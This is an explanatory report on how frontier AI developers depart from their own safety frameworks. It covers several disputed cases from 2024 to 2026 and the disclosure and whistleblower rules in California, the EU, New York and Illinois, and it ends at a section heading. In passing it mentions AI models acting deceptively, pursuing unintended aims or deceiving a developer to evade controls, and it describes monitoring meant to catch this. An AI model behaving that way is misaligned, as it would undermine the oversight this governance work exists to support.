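The engineer can report the missing evaluation more safely if she stays anonymous. OpenAI has run an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, since April 2024. OpenAI says it cannot identify people from the hotline's metadata, and its Compliance staff can ask them further questions without learning who they are. But if only three people knew about the missing evaluation, the manager might still guess who had complained. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore also promise to protect staff from retaliation. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes subtle forms, such as deliberately isolating someone.

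Keeping the manager anonymous makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. OpenAI shares the information in a report, including the names of those involved, only with people who need to know. This protects the manager who skipped the evaluation as well as the engineer. Anthropic must document its findings, but the Responsible Scaling Policy does not require them to name the person who approved the release. A finding that "the evaluation was not completed because of a scheduling error" would meet the documentation requirement. The board could then learn about two such breaches without learning that the same manager was responsible for both.

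A company could put the manager's name in a file that the board can read, even if it doesn't publish the name. It may have good reasons not to publish it. People may be more willing to admit mistakes that they don't expect to see in the news, and a junior manager may have been following instructions. Marshall's file on the launch constraint was not public either, but it had initials beside each cleared flight, so the Challenger commission knew whom to question.

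## What record have actual departures from frameworks left?

Most of what the public knows about departures from AI safety frameworks comes from the developers. Five cases between October 2024 and November 2026 involve Anthropic and OpenAI. In the first, Anthropic admitted it had not fully followed its policy. The others are harder to classify because the developer changed the rule, read it in a way that critics disputed, or argued that it had complied.

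### Anthropic's four shortfalls of 2024

On 15 October 2024, the day version 2.0 of its policy took effect, Anthropic published a short review of how well it had followed the first version. It listed four ways it had fallen short of "the full letter" of the old requirements.

| What the old policy asked for | What Anthropic did | What it changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations every three months | Finished the latest round three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
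| A specified set of placeholder tasks to test autonomy | Used other tasks without updating the policy | Clarified the ambiguous wording |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | Left basic techniques out of some tests | Began tracking such gaps |
| A safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale | Relied on observation and rough predictions in one domain | Noted the difficulty in the new policy |

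The three-day delay probably mattered least. Anthropic said its teams had used the time to get better at drawing out what the models could do.

The missing techniques are more worrying. One, best-of-N, has a model answer the same question several times and counts its best attempt. Another, chain-of-thought prompting, has it reason step by step before answering. A model tested without them can look weaker than it is, so the developer might wrongly conclude that it is below a threshold. Anthropic thought a serious underestimate was unlikely and had noted the limitations in an internal Capability Report.

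Not all four were clearly breaches. Anthropic called the definition of the three-month interval ambiguous, and the old policy only arguably required an update before staff changed the autonomy tasks. The company judged that all four posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better compliance tracking.

In the notice, Anthropic clearly described the requirements and the remedies, but it did not name the model it had tested late, give the dates of the tests, or identify anyone who had agreed to the delay. A reader can't tell whether a manager approved the extra three days in advance or the staff just finished late, which a waiver would have shown. Some of the remedies changed the rules to match what staff had already done. With a six-month interval, for example, the same evaluations would have been almost three months early.

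### The footnote of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic made the revision described earlier, which narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard to exclude more insiders from its scope. It did not admit a shortfall. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed its biology threshold, but it could not rule this out.

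The change affected more than biology, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) applied the same security standard to a model that could help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction and to one that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

There are at least two plausible explanations for the timing. While preparing to apply the standard for the first time, Anthropic may have noticed that it required protection against people who posed little threat, which is close to the company's own explanation. Or Anthropic may have found that it could not meet the old wording before the launch. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, took this less charitable view soon after the release and accused Anthropic of quietly weakening the standard at the last minute so that the company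 could meet it.

"Quietly" is only partly fair, because Anthropic published the new text with the changes marked. But the company did not state whether Opus 4's security would have met the previous version's requirements, so outsiders cannot tell which of the two explanations is right. The revision was not a breach, because the policy let the company revise its rules. In the published notice, Anthropic did not name who proposed or approved the revision, although the policy required the board's approval.

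If Anthropic did have a gap in its protection against insiders, a waiver would have described it and covered only Opus 4. The revision instead lowered the standard for Opus 4 and every later model.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so as a precaution, because it had no definite proof that the model had reached that level but could not rule out the possibility.

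OpenAI's 2025 framework called for three kinds of protection at this level: security controls, safeguards against misuse, and safeguards against misalignment, the danger that the model itself acts deceptively or pursues aims its developers did not intend. The first two were not in dispute. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without the third and had therefore broken California's new AI law.

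OpenAI disputed the claim when Fortune reported it that February. The company conceded the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had intended to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had given this reading in the system card, the safety document it published with the model. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

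OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that loses track of a long task is less likely to carry out a damaging attack on its own initiative, however skilled it is at hacking. The evidence is weaker, since OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It was cautious in treating the model as High without proof, but less cautious about autonomy, where it counted its doubts in favour of release.

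Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, found the text unambiguous. He objected that OpenAI could have updated its framework before the release. That would have put the extra condition in the changelog, where readers look for rule changes, rather than in a document about one model.

The case is still contested, and no court or regulator appears to have decided it. But the record is better than the one from 2024, since an outsider can identify the requirement, OpenAI's reason for thinking it did not apply, and one of the bodies that agreed. OpenAI also published its interpretation with the model rather than waiting for a complaint. However, the document presents a reading of the rule, so it contains no request to depart from it and no date for reviewing the missing safeguards.

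### Did Astra meet the Critical standard?

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and to halt development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Astra was the first test of these promises. The framework described the protections for High models in some detail but left the standard for Critical models for later.

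OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that it met the framework's normal test for a release. It claimed no exception and does not appear to have revised the framework to make the release possible.

OpenAI did not loosen its written rules just before it needed them, but it also seems not to have kept its promise to update them first. Its August announcements did tell the public about new precautions, and OpenAI might argue that they served the same purpose, but it is harder to hold a company to a set of announcements than to a revised framework.

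Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development is harder to judge. It had promised to stop until a Critical standard existed, so its two-week training pause that summer would not have been enough by itself. But OpenAI does not have to treat a threshold as crossed just because it cannot rule that out. It could therefore maintain that the promise had not yet taken effect during the 25 days between 7 August, when it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical level, and 1 September, by which time it had decided that Astra did. After that, whether it kept the promise depends on whether the safeguards it had described amounted to a Critical standard, which OpenAI would have had to decide for itself.

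Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group was responsible for the determination, and the company's leadership was responsible for the release. California's lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face concerns how OpenAI developed and tested its models, so a court could agree with the state without deciding whether Astra was safe enough to release in September.

### Anthropic's moving threshold for AI research

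Anthropic's threshold for AI research has the longest record of the five, partly because the company kept changing how it defined the threshold. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic could rule out that a model had reached the threshold by showing that it could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By 10 February 2026, when the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, it was relying on more subjective assessments.

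Two weeks later, version 3.0 introduced a new test, under which a model would cross the threshold if AI compressed two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Anthropic clarified on 2 April that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, and said this did not significantly change the policy. In July it added the explanation, described earlier, of how the test works if progress would otherwise have slowed.

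It matters whether a test measures progress or productivity, because the two can differ greatly. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that autumn that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates are unreliable, but they would have put the company far past a doubling if the test had measured productivity. Capabilities had grown much more slowly, perhaps because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to run.

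Outside reviewers doubted Anthropic's assessments from early on. In its February Risk Report, the company argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR, which also saw unpublished material, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. When METR (2026) published its reviews in May, it expected Anthropic to change the public report in response.

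Anthropic published its next Risk Report in mid-August. A security blogger's post on ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reads it as still rating the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, because the models had begun to score too highly on Anthropic's best tests for the results to be informative. The post also notes Anthropic's separate disclosure that it had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. This gap sounds more like a missing safeguard than anything else in the dispute about research, but no one could have requested a waiver for it before it was discovered.

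The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but it had not done so when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thought the Trust should at least ask next time. Anthropic had, however, invited METR to examine the speed of its research.

### What METR found

METR spent 11 weeks on the investigation, with access to internal data and staff. It published two documents on 5 November 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold by then.

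The disagreement was about a small margin. Anthropic had written in August that its leading indicators showed progress speeding up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article whose byline also lists a bot, reports METR's calculation that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, which is 1.5 per cent short of a doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July.

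METR's other figure does not show whether Anthropic's progress met the policy's test for a doubling. The Indian Express reports that, since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the rate could well have doubled. The policy also uses a different baseline. Anthropic has to compare its progress with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it had made without such help. It must also be plausible that AI caused a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

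METR thought that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not. In August, Anthropic had been fairly confident that factors other than AI explained the 2025 speedup, but accepted that AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. These positions overlap more than they appear to, because they concern different periods.

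Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He still thought Anthropic had made the right choice, and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

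His reason is serious, because a detailed account of what was accelerating Anthropic's research might well accelerate everyone else's. METR could at least publish its main conclusions about risk and state where they depended on evidence it could not show. That gives readers a better idea of what they are missing than an unexplained gap would. Readers still have to trust METR on the most important point, which is how close the company was to a doubling.

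### The determination of November 2026

Anthropic first announced that it had met the threshold in a document for investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus had to describe the risks to the business. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened.
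- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It had not designated any current model as exceeding it.
- On 10 November, it stated that it had determined that it met the threshold, and removed the sentence about current models.

Anthropic based the determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Including expected doublings makes sense, because the research behind a faster trend is already finished by the time the trend shows up in benchmark scores.

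The day before the third version came out, Anthropic published a system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did not think the model met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one is about a particular model and the other is about how fast the company expected to progress. But someone who read only the system card could easily have concluded that the threshold was still some way off.

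Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, almost certainly this threshold. Techkoll, which relayed that report, also cited an outside reading of the prospectus that described the same change in wording.

Some observers thought the determination was overdue. Ajeya Cotra wrote on 6 November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She works at METR but had no part in the investigation and had not seen the unredacted report. If METR's more worrying scenario is right and the crossing came by 15 July, Anthropic took almost four months to declare it. That delay would not necessarily breach the policy, which makes the threshold depend on the company's own determination. The previous version,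 replaced in February, would have required Anthropic to treat serious doubt as a crossing.

When the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and to use AI to look for security threats and for concerning behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans to test systematically whether its models are aligned and to improve its internal testing for ways around its safeguards. It does not commit to following the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry unless others do so too.

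In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications. One open question is whether it needs outside review, which the policy requires in some circumstances when a Risk Report covers a model above this threshold. Anthropic has determined that the threshold is met but has not said that any existing model is above it, so it could argue that the requirement does not yet apply. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic had also been considering changing the policy to preserve human control over the development of new models.

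The prospectus doesn't name who made the determination. It also doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not discuss, so Anthropic withheld the part of the record that would best explain the decision.

Other critics were less concerned with whether Anthropic had applied its threshold correctly. Techkoll reports that Tegmark, in the Future of Life Institute's statement of 18 November, accused the company of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI was its competitive advantage. The claim about what investors heard is Tegmark's account.

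### The delays announced on 30 November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about slowing down AI development, in which he described several delays. News reports sometimes conflated them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treated the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reported that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

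Anthropic paused general releases because it found that its classifiers for detecting misuse did not yet meet the standard it believed more capable models required. It separately restricted employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. In both cases it waited because it considered its safeguards inadequate, whereas an exception clause would have let it proceed anyway.

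Starting training later would give Anthropic time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. It could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called these steps voluntary and unilateral. The policy apparently did not require them in response to the determination of 10 November. Anthropic had clarified in April that it was free to pause development even when its policy did not require it to.

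A blogger at techtrenches.dev, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objected that no outsider had seen the original training date or would see the new one. He added that the October prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month in training a new model as a business risk. If that was the same delay, the essay presented something already disclosed as a new act of caution. He still thought the delay was probably real, because a company can face legal trouble for false statements in a prospectus.

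He also noted that Anthropic had released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Amodei wrote only that the company had "recently" paused general releases, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the pause began after that date or whether Anthropic thought its classifiers were good enough for those two models but not for stronger ones.

Independent evaluators might eventually be able to answer such questions. Johnson reports that Anthropic had brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and that their access was described as similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz doubted that description, as he had with OpenAI's assessors. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he attributed the shortfall in access to the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property. Amodei had said that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz also saw no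 explanation of how Amodei would recognise that point.

### Who disclosed each case first?

Anthropic was the first to disclose its 2024 shortfalls. OpenAI was the first to announce that Astra might be at the Critical level, and later that it was. The Midas Project made the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI had already published the interpretation that the group disputed.

The other two cases are mixed. Anthropic published the May 2025 footnote itself, but an outside critic connected the change with the release of Opus 4. Anthropic was also the first to say that it might soon meet its threshold for AI research. METR and Cotra then suggested publicly that it might already have met it, a few days before the company announced its determination. In all five cases, the outsiders relied largely on documents the developer had published or evidence it had agreed to show them.

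## What must developers record or disclose by law?

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits developers that sign it to review their own lapses at least once a year. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect in stages until 2028.

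None of the four requires a developer to ask an outside authority before departing from its framework, whereas a launch company must ask the FAA. They differ in what the developer must record afterwards and who can read that record.

| | California | EU code | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | Legal duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | From January 2027 | From 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
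| Must anyone record a departure? | No express duty | Yes, the developer | No express duty | Yes, the auditor, if it is material |
| Must a named person approve or certify it? | No | No | No | The lead auditor signs the audit, but nobody has to sign the departure |
| Who receives the record? | Nobody automatically | The EU's AI Office, on request | Nobody automatically | The company; state officials get a redacted copy |
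| Is it public? | No | No | No | Yes, with redactions |

### California's duty to follow the framework

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using its models internally.

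Promises in a company's framework are now legally binding in California, and the state can penalise the company for breaking them. The state does not set the framework's thresholds or choose its safeguards.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so the public may learn the reason too late to object. For example, the company could weaken a security rule on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March. It would not have to disclose whether the model would have failed the old rule, or who approved the new one.

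The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and "other steps taken to fulfill" the framework. It is not required to list steps the developer skipped.

A separate rule forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. If a developer skipped a promised evaluation and then reported following its framework, it would break both this rule and the duty to comply. If the developer didn't mention the evaluation, the state would have to argue that the omission made the report misleading.

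SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but it makes no such exception to a company's duty to comply with its own framework. A company that honestly misread its framework might therefore have a defence for what it told the public, but not for omitting a safeguard the framework required.

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them. For the smallest company covered, the maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, which may be less than the cost of delaying a major model by a few weeks. The act does not specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether releasing a model without three promised safeguards would count as one violation or three.

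### What reaches the state

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, if any of these hurts somebody. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls is included if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

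A missing safeguard is not in itself a critical safety incident. The damage to the shuttle's seals before the Challenger disaster had hurt nobody, so it would not have met a definition like this either.

The developer must also send the Office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. These summaries cover risk rather than compliance, though one might reveal that a control was missing. The public cannot obtain the summaries or the incident reports under the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office will send the legislature and the governor a yearly report of anonymised, combined information about incidents.

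The state is more likely to learn from an employee that a company has departed from its framework. The engineer in the earlier example discovers that her company released a model without a required evaluation. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If she is one of them, the company may not retaliate against her for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who could fix the problem.

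She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, and failing to follow its own framework is a violation. She does not have to show that the model is dangerous. This makes the protection unusually useful for reporting departures from the framework, because the harm from skipping a test may be impossible to estimate until someone runs it.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except those accused of wrongdoing. OpenAI does not promise either the updates or the quarterly sharing in its published process for safety concerns, so for covered employees the law fills two of the gaps described earlier.

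A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. From 2027, the attorney general will publish an anonymised yearly report on employees' disclosures.

### Is a developer that uses an exception clause still complying?

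In California, a developer that uses an exception in its safety framework and meets the exception's conditions is probably still complying with the framework, as SB 53 requires. This is an inference, because SB 53 does not mention exception clauses. It relies on the exceptions being part of the framework that the developer must comply with.

Suppose a developer's framework requires a filter against biological misuse, and the developer wants to release a model without one. Its legal position would depend on how it went about it:

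- If it used a competitor clause and met every condition, it would probably be complying.
- If the clause required a public acknowledgement and the developer kept quiet, it would be in breach. The attorney general could seek a penalty.
- If it first removed the filter from the framework, it would be complying with the new version, provided that it published the text and a justification within 30 days.
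- If an executive signed a careful waiver for this one model, but the framework had no provision for waivers, the developer would be in breach.

The last result is perverse because the signed waiver would be both the best record of the four and the best evidence against the company. A lawyer would probably advise the company to revise the framework instead of signing a waiver, which would lower the standard for every later model. A developer could avoid the problem by writing a waiver procedure into its framework, because a waiver granted under that procedure would comply with the framework.

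An exception clause can serve as a legal defence only if it is in the framework that the company has adopted for the purposes of the act. For OpenAI, that is the Frontier Governance Framework, which does not include the company's competitor clause. If OpenAI relied on the clause to drop a safeguard that both of its frameworks required, it would still be in breach of the Frontier Governance Framework.

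The same distinction can help OpenAI. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework might not violate the duty to comply, although a misleading public statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk could still break the law.

A very broad exception clause might also make a framework noncompliant. If the clause let the chief executive set aside any safeguard for any reason, the state could argue that the company had not really described how it applies safeguards. Courts must interpret the act liberally to serve its purposes, which would help the state. The company could reply that it only has to describe its "approach", and that it did so accurately.

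Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the company's policy internally, but a judge would interpret it in a lawsuit. One ambiguous sentence can affect whether a framework requires more safeguards, as the dispute over OpenAI's framework and GPT-5.3-Codex shows.

### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signing brings a "presumption of conformity" with the act. According to the code itself, however, following it is not conclusive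 evidence of compliance.

Signatories must assess their own frameworks every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or their adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. Each assessment must cover "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence" since the previous one. If these create a risk of further lapses, the signatory must plan how to fix them.

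This is the clearest duty to record departures in any of the four texts. It does not exempt minor lapses, so the assessment would have to include even an evaluation finished three days late, like Anthropic's in 2024.

The European Commission's text does not expressly require the assessment to be in writing, but signatories must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation. They need to be able to show that they have followed the code to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, and doing so probably requires a written record. They can keep the information in different parts of the company and compile it when the Office asks. Signatories must keep their technical documentation for ten years, but it is less clear that this period applies to key decisions.

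The company must send the AI Office its framework and any updates, unredacted, within five business days of approving them, but it does not have to send the assessment. Each update has a changelog that explains how and why the text changed, which might reveal a lapse that led to a revision. Other lapses would stay in the company's files unless the Office asked. The Office could solve this by routinely asking every signatory for its latest assessment.

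### The Model Report

The AI Office learns more from the Model Report, which the company must normally submit by the time it puts a model on the market. In the report, the company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe how it decided to proceed, and state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. It may redact only what national security law requires it to redact.

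The code's closest equivalent to a waiver concerns security. Signatories that depart from certain listed security measures must adopt alternatives that achieve the same objectives, and justify them in the Model Report. The regulator can therefore see which measure is missing, what replaced it and why.

If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late. The company must provide an interim report in the meantime, but it does not have to include the justification for substitute security measures. No one has to sign the substitution or give it an expiry date, although companies must generally update the full report every six months for their most capable models.

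The code requires signatories to assign responsibility for risk at each level of the company. One way to comply is to give a board committee oversight and have at least one executive monitor risk management without running research or product development. This executive's independence would be similar to that of a NASA Technical Authority, but the code does not require the executive to approve departures from the company's safety framework in advance.

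The public sees much less than the regulator. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish the assessment of their lapses.

An exception clause is a weaker defence under the code than in California. Whatever exceptions its framework contains, a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risks from its model are acceptable. The signatory still writes its own acceptability test, so it could try to build an argument about marginal risk into it. But it would have to justify the test in its framework, which the AI Office receives.

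### Risks from other developers' models

The European Commission's code lets another developer's release remove one set of safeguards. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, but not if it only equals that model. The likely reason is that a thief gains little by stealing a weaker model when a stronger one is free. The exemption is narrower than OpenAI's competitor clause because it covers only security and depends on a release that nobody can reverse.

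Signatories can also skip some work if a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that itself qualifies as safe. For example, they may not have to publish a summary of the Model Report or give outside evaluators access after release. To use this exemption, they must explain in the Model Report how both models meet the criteria. A competitor clause, by contrast, is triggered by a rival's lack of safety.

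The three American states' definitions of catastrophic risk exclude information that a model gives out if people could already find it in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This exclusion would cover a dangerous recipe printed in a library book, but not one available only from a competitor's chatbot. A developer therefore can't rely on the exclusion just because a rival's model already gives the same answers.

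That does not make competitor clauses illegal in those states. Each developer still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and may consider its rivals when choosing them.

### New York from January 2027

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Large developers will have to publish and comply with a framework, justify material changes within 30 days and avoid misleading statements about compliance. An exception clause should therefore have much the same effect as in California, although the Act requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which leaves less room for a vague exception clause.

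Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and will be exempt from public disclosure. The act has no whistleblower provisions, so an employee who reports a departure will have to rely on other laws for protection.

Each large developer must also file a disclosure statement that names three contacts. The main contact must answer questions from the government but does not have to approve or certify anything. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the contacts' names. An early New York State Senate draft from 2025 would have required companies to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, and to provide enough detail for a third party to readily tell whether they had followed their protocols. The amended act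 contains neither requirement.

Legislators also cut the penalties by 90%, to a maximum of $1 million for a first breach and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The new office can make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power, without a new statute, to require developers to report departures, which California does not require.

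### Illinois and the outside auditor

Illinois's SB 315 will require outside audits of compliance. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Most of SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and whistleblower protection similar to California's. The audits and the duty to publish and follow a framework begin a year later.

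Each large developer will have to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, though the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and take no copies.

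The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the rationale for each, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

This would produce a better record than most of the cases in the previous section did. An outside auditor would identify the requirement, give the company's reason for departing from it and sign the report. But the report could describe a missing safeguard in detail without naming the executive who let the release go ahead.

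Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer must keep the unredacted version while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. Officials may ask for access, but the developer can still redact material on grounds such as trade secrets and cybersecurity. A future investigator should therefore have a record to examine, even if the public version omits the important parts.

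More fundamentally, an audit under SB 315 might not mention a release made under a valid exception clause. Auditors must describe deviations from the act's requirements, one of which is that developers comply with their frameworks, and a release under a valid exception would comply. A thorough auditor might still discuss the exception when assessing internal controls. But a developer that wanted a clean audit would have an incentive to write generous exceptions into its framework before 2028.

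The penalties match New York's, and a developer that fails to arrange an audit is also liable.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

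The accord is not law, so it gives companies no legal duty to record a departure, have a named person approve it, send the record to anyone or publish it. The outside auditors could still discover departures that a company had missed or kept to itself, but whether anyone else learned of them would depend on what the company had agreed to disclose. A company that broke the accord could be embarrassed, and perhaps sued under general consumer law if it had misled people about its compliance, but it would face no penalty for the breach itself.

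The federal government can also examine models before release under a voluntary arrangement. Newsday (2026) reports that an executive order signed in June allows officials to spend up to a month vetting the most advanced systems for national security risks. Officials assess what a model can do, not whether its developer has followed a safety framework. In a coalition letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the president to publish the framework for these reviews and objected to a confidential process.

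### Enforcement so far

The reported grounds for California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face come from general law, so the case is not a clear test of SB 53. The state can use those grounds because SB 53 adds to existing law rather than replacing it. A court might find OpenAI's safeguards inadequate without deciding whether the company had followed its framework.

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex alleges a breach of SB 53, but the group cannot seek the act's penalties. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that in all three states only the attorney general can enforce these laws, and that private citizens cannot sue over violations. A convincing public allegation may therefore lead to no enforcement if the attorney general has other priorities.

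By the end of November 2026, the European Commission had held its enforcement powers for less than four months. These powers include requesting information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls. A request for information could reveal a company's assessment of its own lapses, and a recall would cost a developer far more than a $1 million penalty.

The state laws may also face a federal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If a challenge succeeded and Congress passed no replacement, American developers' frameworks would again be largely voluntary promises, with general law as the main remedy for breaking them.

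## Would a waiver procedure suit AI development?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises in its framework to sign a waiver when it proceeds without a required safeguard. A simple rule could require someone outside the team seeking the release to sign a form describing the missing safeguard, and the permission would expire on a set date. A developer relying on an exception clause would complete the same form.

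### The case for a signed record

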